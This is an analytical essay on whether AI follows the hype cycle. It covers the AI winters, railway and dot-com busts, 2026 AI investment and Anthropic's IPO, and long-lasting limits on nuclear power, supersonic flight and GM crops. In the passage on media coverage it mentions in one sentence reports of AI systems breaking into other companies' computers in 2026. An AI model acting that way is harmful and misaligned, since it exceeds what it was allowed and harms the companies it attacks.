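All these counts share a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Gartner draws the curve first, and its analysts then agree on where each technology belongs on it. The charts can show a technology moving along the curve quickly or slowly, or dropping out, but they can't show that expectations of it rose steadily or fell twice. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that "vibe-based data" of this kind make it hard to say much definitively.

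Changing labels probably make completion of the hype cycle look rarer than it is. Linden and Fenn note that machine learning and statistical regression merged in the 1990s to become data mining, and that "push" technology, which sends content to users automatically, survived as a feature of other products. Anyone tracking only the old names would count these technologies as failures. Conversely, Gerard notes that "smartphone" appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

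AI's own record depends heavily on how its technologies are grouped. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were heavily hyped in the 1980s and, according to Linden and Fenn, ended up in niche uses. Generative AI appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report in 2020, according to Fortune (2024). A researcher who treats the two as separate technologies will count one disappointment and one new arrival, while one who treats both as AI will count a single technology that came back after decades.

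The share of technologies that never recover also depends on how long they are given to do so. Gartner now says a technology often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, while Linden and Fenn allowed one or two decades for the slowest. A technology that entered the trough in 2020 might recover after The Economist's 2024 count, so the true share is probably lower than six in ten.

Gartner's analysts chart the technologies their clients are hearing about, so one that spreads quietly may never appear. The charts therefore include too many technologies with a peak, and the share of all technologies that complete the cycle is probably smaller than the share on the charts. Nobody has measured this bias or the others, and some raise the estimate while others lower it. Only a minority of technologies seem to complete the whole cycle, but the charts aren't enough to establish whether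 that share is closer to a tenth or a third.

In 2003, Linden and Fenn of Gartner called the pattern inevitable. In its current description, Gartner says that some technologies drop out before completing the cycle, but it doesn't say how many.

### Whether generative AI entered the trough

Commentators began to describe a slump in AI in the summer of 2024. In August, Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had called generative AI "overhyped" and "wildly expensive", and that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital thought the AI bubble was close to a tipping point. The Economist noted that shares in the Western companies leading AI had fallen by 10% from their peak the month before. It also cited Census Bureau data showing that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. That drop is small enough to be survey noise. The 5.1% figure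 is too old to describe adoption in 2026, but it shows how few American companies were using AI in production when people first said the technology was in the trough.

Evidence that customers were disappointed was stronger in 2025. Quagliotto's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* (2025) cited a finding by the data provider S&P Global that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Companies had trouble accessing data in old computer systems, could not hire enough skilled staff, and worried that a chatbot's mistake would damage their brands. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was rehiring people for customer-service jobs after its chief executive admitted cutting too many. John Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, said many bosses were sliding into the trough and expected it to last until the end of 2026.

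The same article reported that about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, twice as many as in February of that year. Abandoned projects are also an ambiguous sign. Companies that try many cheap experiments will drop many of them, and the share of abandoned pilots may have risen partly because less careful companies joined in. Still, a jump from 17% to 42% in a year is large and hard to explain without some real disappointment.

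Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked* summarises a study by the business school's Juan Pablo Mora-López, David Lopez-Lopez and Olga Rivera-Hernaez, who tested whether generative AI was following the hype cycle. They looked at venture capital investment, the number of new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage, and found sustained growth and no trough. Website traffic dipped in 2023, which they suspected was partly because of university holidays between May and September, but it rose again as companies released better models. Media coverage fluctuated but did not collapse. Esade attributes the pattern to frequent model improvements, which keep resetting expectations.

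This is better evidence than a consensus among analysts because other people can check the data. But most of these indicators measure activity, not satisfaction. Investors may put money into an AI start-up while its customers are cancelling their contracts, and investment would also be growing shortly before a bust. Esade cautiously concludes that any trough may be shorter or shallower than many people expected.

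Counting articles is a particularly awkward way to measure enthusiasm for AI, because it treats warnings the same as praise. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed articles in three major US newspapers and found that the coverage was mostly cautious and concerned with everyday uses. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their tools. A researcher who only counted articles would mistake the reports of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers in 2026 for a new peak of enthusiasm.

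Gartner still placed generative AI in the trough in 2026. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (July 2026), it predicted that at least half of generative AI projects would exceed their budgets through 2028 because of poor technical design and lack of operational know-how. This is a forecast, and Gartner sells advice on avoiding such problems. A project can also run over budget and still be worth having, so the prediction is weaker evidence of disillusionment than the abandoned pilots.

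Linden and Fenn's signs of a trough, such as adoption below 5% and fading media interest, give a more specific test. In mid-2024, AI adoption was close to 5% on the Census Bureau's narrow measure, but far higher if ordinary users are included. Media interest had not collapsed, and Esade reports that the number of AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion kept rising. Many business customers were disappointed, but investors and the public behaved as though there were no trough. So AI does not fit the standard sequence well, although someone who cares only about companies' returns could reasonably say it does.

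This also limits the use of The Economist's recovery rate. Four in ten might be a reasonable estimate of AI's chance of recovering if we knew only that it was in the trough, but AI has hundreds of millions of weekly users, which is not typical of technologies there. According to Gerard, Howard Fosdick, whose article inspired Gartner's curve, advised buyers to look for working uses that people could point to from experience. Such uses would be a better guide to AI's commercial future than its position on the curve.

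### Limits on development are missing from the data

The researchers in these studies recorded articles, searches, papers, patents, investment and positions on Gartner's charts. They did not record when governments or companies restricted a technology, whether its developers would otherwise have gone further, or when the restrictions ended. The Economist's estimate that a fifth of technologies complete the cycle is therefore not an estimate of how likely limits on AI are to fade or last.

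Van Lente and colleagues compared expectations for gene therapy with those for internet telephony and superconductors. But regulators must approve a new gene therapy before a company can sell it, whether expectations are high or low. To learn whether the rules loosened as the field recovered, a study would also have to compare the history of approvals with the history of expectations.

Technologies that never recover would distort the results of such a study. By the arithmetic above, about three in ten stay in the trough, and any rules on them might remain in force for decades because nobody cares enough to repeal them. If few developers still want to build the technology, those rules hold back very little, and counting them as lasting constraints would make limits look more durable than they are. A fair test would include only technologies that someone still wanted to develop. It would also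 need cases such as nuclear power and human cloning, which a chart for corporate technology buyers is unlikely to contain.

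## What happened to AI and other technologies after investment booms

Gartner's charts record what people expected of a technology but not what its developers did after the money ran out, which matters to anyone who expects a financial bust to slow AI. AI has been through two "winters", periods of several years in which funding and interest fell sharply, and railways and the internet went through larger busts. Technical work continued through all of these, and the laws that followed dealt mostly with money.

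### The first AI winter

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American defence and intelligence agencies paid for research on translating Russian by computer. In 1964 the government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to judge the results. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also thought the country had enough translators. The government had spent about $20 million on the research by then and spent little more afterwards. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, wrote that the report virtually ended such research in the United States for over a decade.

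Work on machine translation continued where organizations still needed translations. In 1970 the US Air Force began using Systran, a program by Peter Toma, to translate Russian. The European Commission bought a version in 1976. In 1977 a program from the University of Montreal started translating Canadian weather forecasts into French.

Britain's cuts covered more of the field. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI and published his report in 1973. Lighthill thought AI had not produced the major effects its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows so quickly with the size of the problem that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. The council withdrew most of its support, and AI research in Britain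 shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million of public and private money into advanced computing over five years. The governing party had changed twice by then, so the cut meets both conditions for a lasting constraint. The cut ended largely because Britain feared competition from Japan, and Alvey was the government's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers for AI. The Japanese project relied on logic programming, which researchers at Edinburgh had helped develop and had kept working on while funding was scarce. In 1977, David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh produced a compiler that made the logic language Prolog fast enough for practical use.

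In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had funded AI laboratories generously and with few conditions. In 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct link to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers kept asking for practical results. From 1971 the agency spent about $3 million a year on developing programs to understand speech. The best program, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words by 1976 and broadly met the project's targets, though only for sentences with a restricted grammar. DARPA did not fund the next stage and returned to speech recognition only in the mid-1980s.

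Other funders continued to support parts of the field. IBM continued its own speech research, and its statistical methods later became standard. The National Institutes of Health supported medical AI at Stanford, where researchers built some of the first expert systems. Records of total AI spending in the 1970s are incomplete, so it is hard to say how far funding fell overall.

### Expert systems and the second winter

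Expert systems brought funding back to AI. One, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on AI and the hardware to run it. Start-ups sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

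The market for Lisp machines, which histories of the field usually put at about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 after ordinary workstations became powerful enough to run the same programs for less. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, because a change in the customer's business could mean rewriting many rules. DARPA's new head of computing research, Jack Schwartz, cut AI funding sharply. In *The Brain Makers* (1994), the journalist Harvey Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993.

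The main phase of Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after the government had spent more than $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel computers but few programs that anyone wanted to buy. The government offered the software free to anyone.

Some of the research behind today's models dates from this winter. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and within a decade banks were using its successors to read millions of cheques a day. Cheaper hardware had ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but it helped researchers. Neither winter led to a law restricting AI research, so researchers could continue whatever work they could afford.

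### Britain's railway mania

Railway shares in Britain roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. Interest rates were low, the established lines paid good dividends, and investors could buy new shares with a small deposit, paying the rest when the company called for it. In 1846 Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of new line, nearly twice the length of the network open the year before. Then interest rates rose and the companies called for the unpaid money. By 1850 shares had fallen by about two-thirds from their peak, and about a third of the mileage Parliament authorised during the mania was never built.

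Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at about £44 million, or roughly 7 percent of national income. By 1850 it had dropped by more than half. Many investors lost their savings, but the network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850 and about 9,000 in 1860, and passenger journeys more than doubled during the 1850s.

Parliament responded to the bust with an act in 1850 that made it easier for companies to abandon lines they had promised to build. After a later banking crisis, an 1868 act required companies to publish accounts in a standard form. The strictest safety rules followed an accident in June 1889, when runaway carriages from a crowded excursion train near Armagh collided with another train, killing about 80 people. Within three months Parliament passed an act letting the government require automatic brakes on passenger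 trains and signalling that kept trains apart.

### The dot-com and telecom crash

The Nasdaq Composite index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. American venture capital investment dropped from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, but most of it was unused, and the price of network capacity collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

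Internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash, from about 400 million users in 2000 to a billion in 2005. Over the same period, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3 percent to about a third. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value while its sales rose every year. Wikipedia started in 2001 and YouTube in 2005, and YouTube depended on cheap bandwidth that companies had helped pay for before they went bankrupt.

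The main American law to come out of the crash was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at WorldCom and the energy trader Enron. The act requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and assess their financial controls, and it created a board to oversee auditors. Congress later exempted smaller and newly listed companies from parts of the act, much as Coffee's theory would predict, but kept the main duties. The act did not limit the development of the internet. Anthropic became subject to it when the company listed its shares in November 2026, so the act now affects how Anthropic accounts for the cost of a training run, but not whether it may carry out the run.

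### Why the limits ended

Busts limit development by taking away money. The limit ends when investors and governments want to spend again, without anyone having to repeal a law or rule. That can take a long time, as it did for AI researchers in Britain.

A bust also hits expensive projects hardest, regardless of their risk. In the AI winters, large programmes closed while people with modest budgets kept working. Those winters may be a poor guide to frontier AI, because LeCun could train his postcode reader on a single workstation, while the most capable models of 2026 need whole data centres. A severe bust now could slow frontier AI more than the earlier winters slowed AI research, but barely affect cheaper work on smaller models.

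### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the pace of this investment "unprecedented historically". It may be the fastest, but British railway builders used a larger share of their country's output. The table compares the three booms, assuming US output of about $32 trillion a year. The share-price figure for 2026 comes from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

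| | Railway mania | Internet and telecom boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of national output | About 7% (Britain, 1847) | A little over 1% (US telecom companies, 2000) | About 2.3% (four companies' worldwide plans for 2026, against US output) |
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds (railway shares, 1845–50) | 78% (Nasdaq, 2000–02) | More than 11% (Nasdaq, early October to 19 November 2026) |
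| Main assets | Track, bridges and tunnels | Fibre-optic cable | Chips, buildings and power connections |

If the AI boom ends badly, the assets it leaves behind may matter most. Track and cable were still useful decades after their first owners had failed, but chips age much faster. 聯合新聞網 reports that Microsoft now spends about 75 percent of its capital expenditure on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Someone who bought a bankrupt company's data center would get a lasting building and power supply, but might have to replace the chips within a few years. A long AI bust would therefore leave less behind than the railway mania did.

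The companies doing the spending are very profitable. Seven large technology companies, including the four above, had combined third-quarter revenue of $645 billion and net profits of about $142 billion, according to LaC News24. Much of this came from phones, advertising and other businesses that predate the AI boom. Cloud revenue is a better guide to demand for AI. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 percent, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

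But investment is using up the cash. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, dropped to about $9 billion in the quarter, and Microsoft's fell 27 percent to $18.6 billion. According to LaC News24, Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies that the largest cloud companies will spend about $163 billion more than they bring in.

Frontier model developers are growing even faster than the cloud companies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew forty-five-fold in a year and a half, from $376 million in early 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic bate recordul pentru cea mai mare listare bursieră din istorie* (2026). Computing costs were 58 percent of revenue, down from about 150 percent a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million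 in the previous one, according to Rai's *Anthropic IPO*.

OpenAI's revenue is less certain because its shares are not publicly traded. The company told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In September, Axios had put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion.

### The November sell-off and Anthropic's share offering

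On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent (NDTV, 2026). The day's losses exceeded $2 trillion. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (KJZZ, 2026) attributes them to fear that the new Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centers. *Tech Rout Wipes Out $2.5 Trillion, With AI Investors Anticipating Heavier Scrutiny* (McKay, 2026) gives weak earnings reports from AI companies as another cause. McKay also cites a Wall Street Journal calculation that this was the Nasdaq's largest one-day loss in dollars.

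Chipmakers and small infrastructure companies suffered most. During the session, Nvidia fell 9.3 percent and its competitor AMD 17.3 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet fell only about 2 percent. "Neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power, had already been struggling to borrow since interest rates rose in late summer. The price of insuring against a CoreWeave default reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 percent of the data center capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

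In this case a possible law affected the supply of money before it passed. The new Congress would not meet until January. If lenders charge more because they expect restrictions, construction can slow even if the restrictions never become law. That effect would probably fade once investors stopped expecting them.

Investors were still backing AI. On 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70–78, and raised $81.3 billion for itself and its founders. A separate private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. The total of about $107 billion slightly exceeds what American venture capitalists invested in all companies in 2000, before adjusting for inflation. Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record, excluding the extra shares that underwriters can buy later. Including those shares,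 SpaceX had raised about $86.3 billion in June, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Priced the Biggest IPO on Record* (2026).

Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. In the same week, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value, though they later recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The offer valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below the highest earlier estimates. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers had thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a briefing on its finances and the 5 November sell-off, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion.

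A good start does not predict much about a share's first year. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the largest share offerings ever and found that in more than half, the shares fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

### The argument that AI is different

Many dot-com companies sold shares before they had much revenue, whereas Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, to $81 billion. Computing capacity is also short, whereas telecom companies in 2001 owned cable that nobody was using. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter of 2026 because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

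The technology is improving quickly too. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the acceleration. The ALPAC committee and Lighthill recommended against spending because the programs of their day did not do enough, an argument that would be hard to make about the models of 2026.

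This makes a repeat of the AI winters unlikely in the near term, but it offers less protection against a crash like that of railways in 1845 or dot-coms in 2000. Railways and the internet both worked and were useful, but investors lost money because they had paid or borrowed too much.

### The argument that it is another bubble

Worries about share prices came before worries about debt. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said seven companies made up 33 percent of the S&P 500's value, a higher concentration than during the dot-com bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). But its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said AI companies were relying mostly on shareholders' money, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread through the financial system, according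 to Realtid's *IMF*. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) still thought circular financing had only a modest effect on financial stability.

In a circular deal, a large technology company invests in an AI developer or helps it borrow, and the developer promises to buy the company's chips or computing services. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion in equity, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If the developer fails, the investor loses both its stake and a customer, and may have to cover debts it guaranteed (Financial Express, *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*, 2026). By November, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt (EconoTimes,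 *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*, 2026).

Anthropic has ties of this kind. Google bought shares in its private sale and is also one of the suppliers from which Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing. That is about eleven years of Anthropic's revenue at October's rate. The commitment would quickly become smaller relative to revenue if sales kept growing as they have, but if growth stalled, Google would have a weaker customer and a less valuable investment.

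Debt outside these deals is also growing. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount, Morningstar reports. It estimates their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, at more than $4 trillion.

Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated that AI companies would probably need $3 trillion a year in revenue to earn adequate returns on their investments, according to McKay. The seven companies counted by LaC News24 together take in about $2.6 trillion a year from everything they sell. Dudley's figure seems to reflect the scale of the industry's ambitions, so AI companies may not need that much soon, but it gives an idea of how much growth investors already expect.

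Falling prices add to the strain. By 18 November, Nvidia's shares had lost about 35 percent since early October, with part of the fall coming after its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again. OpenAI said the cuts had increased usage. Telecom companies also gained users as prices fell, but many still could not repay what they had borrowed when prices were high.

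The railway mania is probably the closest match to the current AI boom. The product works and demand is real, but investors have committed money, some of it borrowed, on the assumption that growth will continue.

### Warnings from central banks

None of the main institutions is predicting a crash. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was more likely to spread to others. It also said that earlier falls in AI shares had done little damage to other markets. One of those falls came in July, when the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell AI investments bought with borrowed money, according to Realtid. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reported that the bank warned in September of a "sharper correction"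 than July's. The bank had earlier estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British output by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

The bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also counts a loss of public trust among the risks of AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If he is right, alarm about AI could help cause a bust even without new laws.

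The IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than expected, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If so, lenders who financed too many data centers could lose heavily while AI development continued or even sped up, because more companies could afford to train advanced models. The makers of Lisp machines went out of business in much the same way. A crash in AI shares alone would therefore not show that development had slowed.

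### What a bust would do to frontier AI

A bust would probably take time to affect the most capable models. Praveen Agrawal, who heads the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028, but that later projects face more risk. He was talking about restrictions on data centers, but the same delay would apply if lenders pulled out. Spending on British railways also peaked two years after railway share prices did. Companies can stop half-finished projects, though, so the 2028 date is uncertain.

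The largest companies would be the last to run out of money. Anthropic has just raised enough to get through a period when it can't borrow, but it depends on suppliers that may not have raised enough to do the same. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its suppliers lose access to financing, computing capacity it has ordered could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

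A developer short of computing capacity would have to choose between serving customers, who bring in revenue now, and training a new model, which might bring in revenue later. It could well favour the customers. Use of AI would then keep growing while the most advanced models improved more slowly, which is close to what supporters of limits on training want. The slowdown would last only until capacity became available again. Competition could also lead developers to favour training instead, since a company that skipped a generation of models might lose its customers to one that did not.

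A bust could also make governments less willing to restrict AI. KJZZ notes that AI has become a big driver of the American economy and that many people own AI shares through their retirement savings. Politicians facing a recession might drop restrictions on data centers to revive investment.

A bust could lead to a more durable limit through financial regulation. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend curbing borrowing in the AI sector with measures such as capital requirements and limits on how much of a bank's lending can go to it. Regulators might find such rules much easier to adopt after a crash. A cap on bank lending to data center builders would still apply when lenders became optimistic again, and it could restrict the largest training runs even though it was written to protect banks.

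## Technologies that were held back for decades

A bust holds a technology back only until funding returns. Governments, scientists and protesters have restricted some technologies for far longer, in one case for more than fifty years. Five such cases are relevant to whether anyone could restrain AI for long. In some, the limit stopped people who were ready to go ahead, but in others it is much less clear that anyone would have built much without it.

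### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, then none for about thirty years. They finished none of the reactors they ordered from 1975 to 1978. Reactors ordered earlier kept opening into the 1990s, but the next ones that utilities both ordered and completed, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

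The legal limits came mostly from the Atomic Energy Commission and, from 1975, its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A utility needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it, and regulators often changed the safety requirements in between, so builders had to redo finished work. State and local governments could also block a plant. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant, which cost about $6 billion, in the mid-1980s. The county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed without ever operating commercially.

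Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, attributes a tenfold rise in American reactor construction costs to safety regulation, which probably overstates the effect of regulation. Utilities cancelled about 40 reactors between 1974 and 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade, and utilities had ordered plants to match. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity use grew less than half as fast, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors.

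High interest rates hurt reactors more than other power plants because a reactor takes about ten years to build and earns nothing until it runs. At 8 percent interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of a ten-year project grows into a debt of $2.16. At 14 percent, not unusual for a utility in the early 1980s, it grows to $3.71. High rates also increased the cost of every delay that regulators caused, so it is hard to divide the blame between interest rates and regulators.

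*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to things other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. France also faced high interest rates, but its state-owned utility, which built the same few designs repeatedly, still completed more than 50 reactors. According to Korzekwa, French construction costs rose after 1970 too, but much more gradually.

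Falling demand explains the collapse in orders reasonably well, even without any change in regulation. Regulation better explains why the industry struggled to restart, though cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities from building reactors from the 1990s on. Korzekwa estimates that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and that limits on nuclear power have caused thousands of deaths a year in some countries, but regulation caused only part of these losses.

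Federal rules on nuclear power have eased since 2024. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors and directed the NRC to stop limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia had already repealed state restrictions between 2016 and 2022. Demand has also returned, partly because of AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

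Federal law never banned nuclear power, but a commercial developer still needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build and run a reactor. Faster licensing may not be enough to get many new reactors built. The Vogtle reactors went through a simplified licensing process but still cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

### Supersonic flight over land

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to building a supersonic airliner, and Boeing won the contract in 1966. Any aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* recounts that the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and spent his evenings writing to congressmen, mayors and newspaper editors. Congress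 stopped funding the airliner in 1971. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country.

Shurcliff's campaign may have mattered less to the cancellation than it appears. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, notes that costs were rising fast by the time Congress acted, and that the engineers may have been unable to solve their technical problems.

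The FAA wanted to prevent sonic booms, but it banned supersonic speeds over land because nobody could then monitor booms well or say how loud a boom people would accept. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency acknowledged in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. It still kept the ban through ten presidencies. In 1986 it also began trying to write noise rules for supersonic aircraft near airports, but it withdrew its proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research.

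In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal in July 2026. Under the proposed rule, an operator could fly at any speed if it showed that the boom would raise air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 1.94, almost 18 times as much. Pilots can sometimes stay under the limit by choosing an altitude and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards.

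The FAA had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so supersonic flights over land were still banned without a special authorization, which is available only for listed research and testing purposes (DLA Piper, 2026). The agency aims to finish this rule and a separate one on takeoff and landing noise by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). It is acting before anyone has tested how the public responds to the new aircraft. NASA built the X-59 for that test, but as of late October the plane had not yet flown over the chosen communities, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026).

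No reliable estimate exists of what the ban has cost. The FAA estimated only the paperwork savings from its proposal, about $2.4 million. Concorde could fly at full speed over the ocean from 1976 to 2003, and only two airlines bought it, so the market over land might have been small too. Boom Supersonic, the start-up closest to replacing Concorde, first ran the core of its engine on 21 November 2026, and its airliner may not carry passengers until the 2030s, according to Sözcü's *Ses hızını aşan yolcu uçaklarını yeniden gökyüzüne çıkaracaklar*. The ban has lasted, but it may have held back very little for much of that time.

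### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

European opinion turned against genetically modified (GM) crops between 1996 and 1999, according to Harrison, who points to two events unrelated to the crops, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and the EU approved no new GM crops until 2004.

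The limit outlasted the moratorium because other rules continued to restrict GM crops. A company needed a risk assessment and then the approval of politicians, who regularly failed to agree. From 2015 each country could also refuse to allow the growing of a crop that the EU had approved, and more than half did. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made with newer gene-editing methods also counted as GM. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and by Harrison's figures the region has 0.05 percent of the world's GM plantings.

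The companies involved were large and lobbied hard. Harrison reports that biotechnology firms spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and that Monsanto spent $5 million on one advertising campaign in Europe. In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (2011), Julian Park and colleagues estimated the loss to European farmers at €443–929 million a year. That loss was small for an economy of the EU's size, and consumers barely noticed it. The EU also restricted growing GM crops far more than using them, and kept importing millions of tonnes of GM soya for animal feed.

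On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted lighter rules for some gene-edited plants by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Parliament gave pest resistance, higher yields and lower pesticide use as its reasons in *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Once regulators verify that a plant has only a few changes of a kind that ordinary breeding could have produced, they will treat it like any other plant. The rules apply two years after they enter into force, so farmers will not benefit before 2028.

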